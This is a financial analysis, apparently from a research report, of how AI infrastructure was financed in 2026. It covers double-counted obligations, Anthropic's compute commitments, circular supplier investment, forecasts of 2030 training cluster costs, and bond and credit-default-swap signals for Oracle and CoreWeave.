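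Even a correct total of obligations can count the same equipment more than once. Nvidia has $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders the parts for them from its suppliers, the total includes both orders, even though Microsoft's payment will cover the cost of the parts.

Adding more totals increases the overlap. A developer may use a hyperscaler's lease to get a construction loan, so the same building appears in both the Federal Reserve's lease count and its count of AI-related borrowing. The Federal Reserve also puts large American banks' exposure to AI-related companies at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Some of that exposure consists of the same loans, counted as the lenders' assets.

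*Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads* (Mark, 2026) makes the simplest version of this error by adding the debt to the other obligations. Michael Barr, the governor, had given the two figures separately and called the larger one, $3 trillion, a "potential maximum nominal value".

The $3 trillion is more useful for showing how losses could spread, which was the Federal Reserve's purpose. If a weaker company fails, a larger one may have to pay its lenders or keep paying for capacity nobody wants. An investor who looked only at Nvidia's or Broadcom's recorded debt would miss that risk. But the figure mostly shows what these companies will have to pay out rather than money available for training.

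### Moody's count of leases

In February, Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) made a narrower count and found $969 billion of undiscounted lease payments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, nearly three times the $231 billion of a year earlier.

Only the $662 billion is comparable with the Federal Reserve's figure of more than $1 trillion for leases, because the remaining $307 billion was for leases already under way, which the companies record on their balance sheets. The two counts are also six months apart, and the Federal Reserve's includes Broadcom and Nvidia. Leases have clearly grown quickly, but the counts do not give an exact rate.

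Undiscounted sums can also be too low. Companies include rent for a renewal period only if they are "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70%. They record a residual value guarantee only if a payment is "probable". A company that thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing can leave out both the later rent, because renewal isn't certain enough, and the guarantee, because leaving isn't likely enough, even though it will probably have to pay one or the other.

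Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how large the difference can be. Meta committed to about $12.3 billion of rent over four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20 years. It also guaranteed a value for the buildings that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Together these add about $40 billion to Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction.

Meta would owe that much only if it left as soon as it could, the guaranteed value had hardly fallen and the buildings were worthless. If it left after four years, when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the buildings were worth $15 billion, it would pay $10 billion on top of the rent. If it stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion in total. Both outcomes are plausible, and the $40 billion is too high for leaving after four years and too low for staying 20.

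Moody's counts leases as debt, at their discounted value, once they begin. It expects a large increase in the hyperscalers' debt on this measure, partly offset by higher earnings.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. The table uses figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

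| When Anthropic expects to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| Later, almost all by 2045 | $447.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$895.4 billion** |

A later version of the prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the first year to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

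At a discount rate of 7%, with payments spread evenly within each period, the $895.4 billion is worth about $600 billion today. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because several large contracts end in the early or middle 2030s, which moves more of the later payments toward the start of their period.

About $213.8 billion of the total is for contracts that one side can still end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding a site, a permit or a lender. Anthropic leaves out of the total another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price. The commitments therefore come to about $680 billion without the uncertain contracts, and could exceed $1 trillion if every contract went ahead, including those with no fixed price.

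The firmest part is probably the minimum spending that Anthropic has agreed with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. But a cloud company has to deliver the capacity before it gets paid, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

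Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much less firm. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Payments from October 2026 onward would total $40 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion at any time.

Amazon, the supplier, records the same promises as future revenue. Anthropic's $110 billion makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. Amazon also has to lease buildings and order chips to provide the capacity, and the Federal Reserve includes those commitments in its $3 trillion count. One server can therefore be counted in Anthropic's commitments, Amazon's contracted revenue and the Federal Reserve's total.

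The June chip loan has the same problem. The vehicle that owns the chips owes up to $34.5 billion, Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of that, and Anthropic will pay about $41 billion in rent over five years if the earlier estimate is right. Adding the three amounts gives about $105 billion for $35.3 billion of chips.

Anthropic can easily make the payments due in the first year, but the following years are harder. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average about $116 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third quarter's pace. Revenue has to grow by about 70% to equal those payments, before counting salaries and other costs. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

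Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. He said it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, meaning it expects faster growth about nine times out of ten. If that estimate is sound, the company should usually be able to pay for the capacity. But past forecasts of its revenue have been far off, so the 10th percentile is hard to estimate.

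### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Economists and regulators call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Barr said in a speech that hyperscalers and chip designers have invested more than $100 billion in shares of AI labs and cloud start-ups (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

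Amazon's investment in Anthropic is the best-documented case. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, and Anthropic could draw another $15 billion from Amazon under an existing agreement. If Anthropic spent all $33 billion on Amazon's cloud, that money would cover 30% of the $110 billion minimum. At least 70% therefore has to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or lenders.

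Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for chip rent are an even more direct form of supplier finance. Rijo found that the contract does not allow any of the money to be paid in cash, so counting the notes as money raised and the rent as money spent would record two cash flows that never happened.

Such deals are arguably ordinary supplier finance. Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment, and a supplier is often a sensible lender or investor because it understands the product and can find another user for it. The amounts are also small for the largest suppliers. The $18 billion that Amazon invested over about three years is 11% of its operating cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026.

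Suppliers also have limited control over what the lab does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its nonvoting shares. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no investor has kept all its business.

Critics, including the European Central Bank, worry that these deals hide how much real demand there is. At Google Cloud's 36% operating margin, a cloud company that invested $10 billion in a lab and got it all back as rent would report $3.6 billion of operating profit on money it had supplied itself. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer.

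Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent start-ups the money to buy their products. The sales looked real until many of the start-ups went bankrupt. The AI deals are mostly equity investments, so a struggling lab does not have to repay the money, but the supplier can still lose all of it.

Which side of the disagreement is right depends on whether the lab would have bought the same computing without the supplier's money. For Anthropic in 2026, the answer seems to be mostly yes. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, enough to cover the $18.8 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure, including computing for research, although it also had other costs. Cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half, so it depends on them to sell its models, but the buyers there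 are largely other businesses spending their own money.

OpenAI depended much more on investors in 2025, when it probably paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, more than its total revenue. That spending depended on investors' confidence, but Microsoft was not simply paying itself, because most of the new money that year came from other investors.

Barr expects that labs and cloud start-ups will eventually need paying customers to replace their suppliers' money. He is less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. That view seems reasonable for Amazon or Alphabet, but it is less reassuring for smaller companies, which depend on the same investments.

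### Borrowing to buy shares in a lab

An investor can also borrow the money it puts into a lab. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025, said it would borrow from Mizuho Bank and other lenders for the first payment. That money counts toward the debt totals when SoftBank borrows it and again toward the venture totals when SoftBank buys the shares. If OpenAI then spends it on computing, it becomes revenue for a cloud company, which may spend it on chips.

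For the lab, this is still equity because the lab owes the bank nothing. But SoftBank has to repay the loan even if OpenAI's next training run fails, so venture totals include some borrowed money, and that debt does not appear in the lab's accounts.

Such loans can make an investor less reliable. Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion to buy lab shares and pledges other shares worth $25 billion, and the bank caps the loan at half the value of the collateral. If the pledged shares fall by 36%, to $16 billion, the cap falls to $8 billion. The investor must then repay $2 billion, perhaps by selling some of its holdings, or pledge more shares. Either way, it will have less money for the lab's next round.

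An investor that pledges shares in AI companies is especially exposed to a fall in AI share prices, which reduces its collateral just when labs may also find it harder to raise money elsewhere. The lab keeps the $10 billion it has already received. But if it is counting on another $10 billion from the same investor next year, its plans depend partly on a bank's willingness to lend and on the share prices of other companies.

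## Estimates of the financial limit on training

Forecasts of the cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 range from $200 billion to more than $1 trillion. Forecasters disagree partly about how fast AI will grow and partly about which sources of money to count. Some start from national income, and others from what labs earn or what lenders will supply.

### Forecasts made before the boom

In 2020, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the most anyone would pay for one training run, as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. She expected the cost of the most expensive final run to be about $1 billion in 2025 and to double roughly every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She reasoned that large technology companies could pay this because each had about $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more. This reasoning covers cash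 and debt, but not venture capital or revenue from AI.

Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to set a ceiling. She inferred from them that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years, and rounded this up to 1% for five years because advanced AI would be worth more than either project. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, so the largest possible run would cost 1% of one year's GDP.

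Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used a threshold of 1% of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021. It found that the cost of a training run would pass this threshold in 2032 if it kept growing at its past rate, with a 90% confidence interval from 2031 to 2036. The study's preferred forecast assumed slower growth.

Cotra's near-term figure has been fairly accurate. The trend that Cottier and colleagues found puts the cost of the most expensive training run at $1 billion around the start of 2027, a year or two later than she expected. If costs then keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, they pass $233 billion in early 2033.

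Total spending has grown much faster. Analysts expected the five hyperscalers alone to invest $777 billion in 2026, or 2.6% of America's GDP of about $30 trillion, although some of that goes abroad or pays for things like warehouses. But no single developer gets close to 1% of GDP. OpenAI's compute budget for the year is about $50 billion, which is less than 0.2%. Cotra's factor of five also looks low, since OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final runs. At that ratio, the same national effort would pay for a final run half as large.

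In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving signals between chips, and concluded that a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible by then. Electricity would be the first constraint, followed by chip production. Epoch estimated that the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but left open whether anyone would pay for it, so its 2030 limit does not account for the money available.

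Epoch AI suggested that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year, for example, might persuade investors. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue came from several models, but it is close to Epoch AI's example.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the money for frontier training would become available. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he counted all AI investment worldwide. He also argued for using the cost of a whole cluster rather than the cost of a training run, because a lab that wants one of the world's largest clusters can't rent it for just three months. The table compares his forecasts for 2026 with what happened. The revenue figure, from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, is for Amazon's cloud business, including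 its own chips.

| | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World investment in AI | $500 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
| Largest training cluster | Tens of billions of dollars, one gigawatt | About $40 billion for one gigawatt |
| AI revenue of one large technology company | $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 | More than $50 billion a year |

Investment has run at about twice the level Aschenbrenner forecast, while revenue has been lower than he forecast. He expected a single bond sale of several hundred billion dollars once a company passed the $100 billion mark. So far, only the five hyperscalers combined have borrowed that much in a year. For 2030, he projected $8 trillion in annual investment and a single cluster costing over $1 trillion and using 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

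### What past booms can show

Aschenbrenner defended these sums by citing historical precedents. British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's GDP. The same share of United States GDP would be about $11 trillion over a decade. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001.

AI's place on this scale depends on what counts as AI investment. Tunguz (2025) put AI infrastructure at 1.6% of American GDP, above the telecoms boom at 1.2% but far below the railways of the late nineteenth century at 6.0%. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gives 3.5%, or more than $1 trillion a year, but about three-quarters of that is software development, much of which is unrelated to AI. The speed of the increase is clearer. In a comparison by Vanguard, AI investment rose by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in under four years, generally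 faster than in four earlier booms.

These comparisons show that an economy can supply the workers and materials for a boom this large, but they are much weaker evidence that investors will keep paying for it. According to the World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, a financial crisis in Europe in the 1870s led investors to sell more American railway bonds than other buyers would take. Telecoms companies owed about $1 trillion when their boom ended, and 23 of them went bankrupt. The railways and cables remained useful, but many of their investors lost their money.

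Government funding on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project would add less than a sixth to the hyperscalers' investment. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, each program peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which is about $120 billion today. Yet Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* finds that an American project on that scale could carry out the 2030-sized run by the end of 2027. The project would also take over private companies' chips, so one run could use computing power that rival labs now divide between them.

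### Projected clusters for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates from current trends. The cost of the hardware in the largest clusters has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the cost of training runs has grown by a factor of two to three a year. If these trends continue, by 2030 a cluster would cost about $200 billion and a training run would use about ten gigawatts.

Those two figures are consistent only if the cost per gigawatt falls a lot. At $42 billion per gigawatt, as in the earlier example, a ten-gigawatt cluster would cost $420 billion and a four-month run on it about $33 billion, both considerably more than the projection implies. Epoch AI expected developing a model to cost "billions of dollars".

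In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, projected the cost of the largest training systems from two clusters. The largest systems of 2024 had 100,000 chips and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, planned for 2026, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At that growth rate, about 2.35 times a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 price "borderline plausible" but thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

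The 2028 price looks much less extreme now. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion from private investors in May, sold shares in an $81 billion offering in November and arranged nearly $100 billion of financing for chips. The 2030 price still looks extreme, because one lab's cluster would cost as much as all five hyperscalers together expected to invest in 2026.

Nesov's newer estimates, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), start from a forecast of how much AI computing capacity the world will have. They give a leading lab 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 10 a year later and 40 at the end of 2030. The lab would use about 7 gigawatts to pretrain its 2030 model and 11 for its 2031 model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.)

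| Forecast | Power for one run around 2030 | Price of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | 100 gigawatts | More than $1 trillion |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | — | $770 billion |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10 gigawatts | $200 billion |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 2026 | 7 gigawatts | About $290 billion at today's prices |

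The last row includes only the cost of the computing that the lab uses to train the model. The lab's full 40 gigawatts would cost about $1.7 trillion to build and $400 billion a year to use. Nesov derived the capacity from expected supply, so the estimate does not show that a lab could pay for it.

### The case that finance won't be the immediate limit

In August 2026 Epoch AI argued that investors should be more willing to finance Anthropic once it had grown, since they had been willing to finance it when it was much smaller. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of its nearly $50 billion of debt before that revenue rose sharply. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February.

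Epoch AI also expects lending to get easier as more deals are made. The early deals provide standard contracts and market prices. Once the chips are running and earning rent, lenders will have a payment record to assess, and more of them should be willing to lend.

The next deal partly confirmed this. In October Broadcom arranged $63 billion for more Anthropic chips, nearly twice as much as in June. However, the banks stayed only after they won stricter terms, so the practice has made the loans larger but not clearly easier to get.

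The amount of debt this example suggests could be raised now depends on which revenue figure the lenders relied on. The debt was more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the announcement. The same multiple of its third-quarter revenue, $68 billion a year, would be about $380 billion, enough for nine one-gigawatt sites. However, the chip loan closed in June, when lenders could already see revenue of more than $47 billion. The debt was only slightly more than that, and the same ratio applied to third-quarter revenue gives about $72 billion.

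Both sums assume that Broadcom and Google keep guaranteeing most of the debt. Anthropic borrowed only $4.5 billion for its chips without such support, about a tenth of its annualised revenue in May. The same share of its third-quarter revenue would be $6.5 billion. Investors might have lent more, since nobody tested the limit, but there is no evidence that they would lend $380 billion on Anthropic's own credit.

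Other large plans also depend on financing from suppliers. SpaceX wants to build ten gigawatts of computing capacity without a hyperscaler's finances, and its customers can cancel with 90 days' notice, which makes their contracts poor security for a loan. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help by financing some of the chips it sells. At $42 billion a gigawatt, the plan would cost about $420 billion, so even a guarantor as strong as Nvidia would take a very large risk on one customer.

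### The case that revenue sets the limit

Nesov argues that a lab can sustain only the computing its revenue will pay for. On a long contract, a gigawatt of computing costs a lab $10 billion to $15 billion a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) estimates that one of Anthropic's chip contracts costs about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts, which is a similar price. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the same range, $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

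Nesov thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach about $100 billion of revenue if more people used models not much better than those already available. Each could then afford about five gigawatts for all purposes, and companies as rich as Google and Meta could keep up. Spending more than that would require much better models and a larger share of debt. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* reaches a similar scale of spending by starting from costs instead of revenue. It estimates that a five-gigawatt training system would cost at least $50 billion a year, and that the lab's whole computing bill would be $100 billion if half of it went to serving customers.

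If revenue stopped growing at that level, the computing power of the largest training systems would keep growing, but much more slowly. Nesov estimates that it has been growing about 3.55 times a year. Better chips account for a factor of only 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. With flat spending, systems that grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to grow 2,000-fold again.

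Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* made several objections. One expected Nvidia to lose most of its profit margin, which would make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that a one-time saving of 60% would be worth less than three of the 22 years. Another reader estimated from chip production that growth after the slowdown would be 1.56 times a year. That is still far below the current pace, so the dispute is about how sharp the slowdown would be. AI progress would probably slow two or three years after growth in computing did, because labs take time to make full use of their existing machines.

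Anthropic's accounts support Nesov's arithmetic. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent on computing at an annual rate of $40 billion, or 58% of revenue. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that pays for 2.6 to 4 gigawatts. Nesov separately estimated that Anthropic would have about 3 gigawatts of its own at the end of the year.

The $100 billion plateau looks more doubtful. If Anthropic's revenue grows by 47% again in the fourth quarter, it will reach $25 billion, or $100 billion a year. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* forecasts $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of the year. Even at half the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would pass $100 billion a year in early 2027. The conservative case therefore no longer describes Anthropic. This doesn't refute Nesov, who was describing what labs could earn without much better models, because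 the models of 2026 are much better.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was probably about $29 billion in the middle of 2026, and 58% of that, spent on computing, would be $17 billion. The company planned to spend $50 billion, so investors have to cover much of the difference. It also forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Twelve gigawatts would cost at least $120 billion a year, about four times OpenAI's annualised revenue in mid-2026. OpenAI is therefore a better test than Anthropic of how much spending beyond revenue investors will fund.

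### The case that bond investors set the pace

Lenders' willingness to take on more AI debt could limit spending on training even while labs' revenue is growing. They have to lend years before most of the revenue arrives, and they care about how much AI debt they already own. Tunguz estimates that data centres will need about $4 trillion of new debt over five years, as part of a $5 trillion worldwide programme. That debt would equal about a third of the American corporate bond market and exceed all the world's private credit. Tunguz calls this a venture investor's "naive view of the bond market", but others have made similar estimates.

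*AI is slowing down*, a sceptical essay from June 2026, put data-centre borrowing at barely $250 billion a year. It argued that issuance would have to rise to between $500 billion and $1 trillion, while banks were already worried about "choking" on the debt.

Borrowing has since reached that range by a broader measure. The Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, a pace of about $800 billion a year. Tunguz's $4 trillion over five years also averages $800 billion a year. Lenders have therefore shown that they can supply the money for one year, but not that they will do so for five years in a row as the AI debt they hold grows.

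At interest rates of 6.5% to 7.5%, $4 trillion of debt costs $260 billion to $300 billion a year in interest. Tunguz assumes that lenders want operating profit of three times the interest and that AI companies keep 60% to 70% of revenue after the direct costs of their services. AI revenue would then have to reach $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion by 2030, up from $100 billion to $200 billion now, which requires growth of about 55% a year.

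The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out salaries, research and other costs that come out of the same revenue. Loan repayments provide a useful check, since chips need replacing within a few years. In the one-gigawatt example, payments on $42 billion of debt come to $8.7 billion a year, excluding running costs. On the same terms, payments on $4 trillion would be about $830 billion a year, close to the operating profit that Tunguz requires. By either calculation, lenders who provide the money in 2027 are betting on a very large rise in AI revenue by 2030, and they could stop lending if they lose confidence in that rise, even before revenue disappoints.

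### What the disagreement depends on

*AI in 2030* assumed that labs' revenue would keep tripling each year and pass several hundred billion dollars before 2030. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that. In the third quarter it was twelve times that of a year earlier, and even growth of 47% a quarter comes to more than fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue has probably grown more slowly than the paper assumed.

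Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. Another year at that pace would take it to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Labs' computing capacity only triples each year, so Anthropic would have to earn more than three times as much from each chip. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* considered combined revenue of more than $400 billion by the end of the decade plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined revenue is now roughly $100 billion a year, so it could reach that level by growing a little over 40% a year.

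The financial limit on training also depends on the share of computing that goes to it. In Epoch AI's figures for *AI in 2030*, inference took 60% to 80% of large developers' computing. But Epoch AI doesn't expect inference to crowd out training, because a better-trained model can give equally good answers with less computing. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If raising training to 10 units let it do the same work with 10 units of inference, its total would fall from 101 units to 20. A lab with many customers therefore has a strong reason to train larger models.

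The next table shows the combined effect of revenue growth and the training share. It assumes a lab that wants to use ten gigawatts for one training run and pays $10 billion a year per gigawatt. The lab has revenue of $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and spends 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. The lower training share comes from Nesov's estimate for 2031, in which 11 of 40 gigawatts are used for pretraining.

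| Share of computing used for the run | Total computing bill | Revenue needed | Date if revenue triples each year | Date if revenue grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion a year | $345 billion a year | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 27.5% | $364 billion a year | $627 billion a year | Late summer of 2028 | Mid-2031 |

If revenue stayed at $100 billion, the lab could afford a total of 5.8 gigawatts, with only 1.6 to 2.9 for the training run. Revenue growth therefore matters more than the training share, at least within these ranges. Investors and lenders can bring the dates forward by providing money before the revenue arrives. The size of that shift depends on whether they will lend to labs without a guarantor, and there is still little evidence on that.

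### Counting one source at a time

An estimate based on only one source of money will give a different limit. The table assumes that one company builds the same $420 billion, ten-gigawatt cluster over three years.

| Only source counted | What the cluster needs | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | $140 billion a year | OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 |
| Operating cash flow | $140 billion a year | Alphabet's $180 billion in the year to September 2026 |
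| Bonds | $140 billion a year | Amazon's $99 billion in 2026 |
| Loans secured on chips | $100 billion a year, for the chips alone | Anthropic's two chip deals in 2026, worth $97.5 billion |

The cluster looks barely possible on venture capital alone. The lab would have to raise more than the largest private funding round in history in each of three consecutive years and spend all of it on construction. OpenAI's record round would pay for about three gigawatts of capacity.

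Alphabet's operating cash flow would more than cover the cluster, but only if the company gave up most of its other investment. It already spends more than its operating cash flow, so new cash for a larger cluster has to come from growth in its business or from outside funding. An estimate of what Alphabet could fund would therefore be four gigawatts a year if based on operating cash flow, but zero if based on free cash flow.

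Counting only debt leaves out the equity that lenders require. At the cover of 1.20 in the earlier example, lenders would supply about $350 billion of the $420 billion, and shareholders would have to supply the other $70 billion. That is only slightly more than Anthropic raised in May, so the cluster looks far more affordable with both debt and equity than with equity alone.

If the owner instead borrowed the full price and the lab's payments covered the debt payments by the same margin, the lab would owe about $117 billion a year, including $13 billion of running costs. Anthropic's total computing bill in the third quarter, annualized, was about a third of that.

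## Indicators of how much more money can be raised

In early November 2026 Oracle raised about $20 billion by selling bonds and new shares. On December 4 its shares traded at $98.69 (中金在线, *甲骨文大跌超8%，创近3年新低*, 2026), 15% below the $116 that buyers paid a month earlier. Its bonds were falling too. Fundraising totals for 2026 include the $20 billion, but raising the same amount again would cost Oracle more.

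Current prices and loan terms show what return investors require on new money, whereas the total raised so far reflects past terms. A company's average interest rate hides the current cost of borrowing because old debt usually keeps its old rate. If a company owes $100 billion at 5% and borrows another $10 billion at 9%, its average rate rises only to 5.4%, but a data centre built with the new money has to earn enough to pay the 9%.

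### Reading the price of debt

The spread on a company's existing bonds changes daily as investors trade them. The company's payments on those bonds stay the same, but the spread is a good guide to what the company would pay on new ones.

New bonds usually have to yield slightly more than comparable old ones, or investors would buy the old ones. The extra yield is called the new-issue concession. If a company's ten-year bonds already yield 6.0% and it has to offer 6.15% to sell more, the concession is 0.15 percentage points. A growing concession suggests that investors are struggling to absorb new debt, even if the prices of old bonds are steady.

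Alphabet sold euro bonds at an average spread of 0.84 points in May and 1.02 points in November, according to the Chinese brokerage note *AI投融资跟踪半月报* (姚 and 丁, 2026). The 0.18-point rise combines any change in the concession with the change in the spread on Alphabet's older bonds. It is also small, adding about €11 million a year in interest on €6 billion of bonds. In the same round of sales, Microsoft's dollar bonds had an average spread of 0.6 points and Oracle's 2.91 points.

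The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if a company fails to pay its debts. In mid-October the fee for Oracle was 288 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $2.88 a year to insure $100 of bonds, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026).

The fee implies a rough chance of default:

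yearly chance of default ≈ yearly fee ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

Traders commonly assume that lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default. Under that assumption, Oracle's credit default swap fee of 3.85% on December 4 implies a 6.4% chance of default each year, or about 28% over five years. CoreWeave's fee of 13.14% on November 25 implies a roughly 70% chance over five years. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reported a similar figure of 68%.

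The true chances of default are probably much lower. Sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk, and the fee also rises with demand for protection. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors were buying swaps against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. A bank that has lent heavily to Oracle may buy protection to reduce its exposure even if it expects full repayment. In March the BIS attributed an earlier rise in these fees partly to the volume of new bonds and partly to doubts about whether the data centres would pay off.

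### Oracle, CoreWeave and Alphabet in 2026

The July figure for Oracle comes from 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026) and the December figure from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. CoreWeave's bond yields come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) and Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). CoreWeave's October insurance fee comes from Owen's *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (2026).

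| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Mid-October | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, yearly fee to insure $100 of debt | $2.03 (July 20) | $2.88 | $3.85 (December 4) |
| CoreWeave, yearly fee to insure $100 of debt | — | $10.38 | $13.14 (November 25) |
| CoreWeave, bond yield | 9.675% (June) | About 15% | Above 16% (November 6) |
| Alphabet, average spread on new euro bonds | 0.84 points (May) | — | 1.02 points (November 2) |

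Oracle's fee in July was the highest since records began in 2008, and it has almost doubled since July. The latest jump followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. About half of Oracle's future revenue depends on OpenAI, for which it builds data centres, so bad news about OpenAI raises Oracle's borrowing costs.

Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on December 4. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The dates differ, but lenders seem to be charging Oracle roughly what they charge a junk borrower, although all three agencies still rate it investment grade. A downgrade to junk would therefore raise Oracle's borrowing costs by less than the change in rating implies, unless it forced many funds to sell the bonds at once.

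Oracle will need to borrow for some time. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) reports that Oracle's free cash flow was −$5.4 billion in its latest quarter, and that management doesn't expect it to be positive until the second half of the 2028 financial year.

CoreWeave's position changed much faster. In April, demand was strong enough for it to enlarge a bond sale, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). By mid-October, its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Gavan Nolan, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, treats a fee of 1,000 basis points for insuring a company's debt as a general sign of distress, and CoreWeave's fee has passed that level.

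Part of the October fall may have had little to do with AI. Phillips and Peck (2026) note in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that a high inflation figure briefly pushed the ten-year US government bond yield above 5.30% on the day of the sharpest selling. But the government yield was back to about 4.9% by the end of the month while CoreWeave's kept rising, so the inflation figure cannot explain that later rise. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes misunderstands a new type of company.

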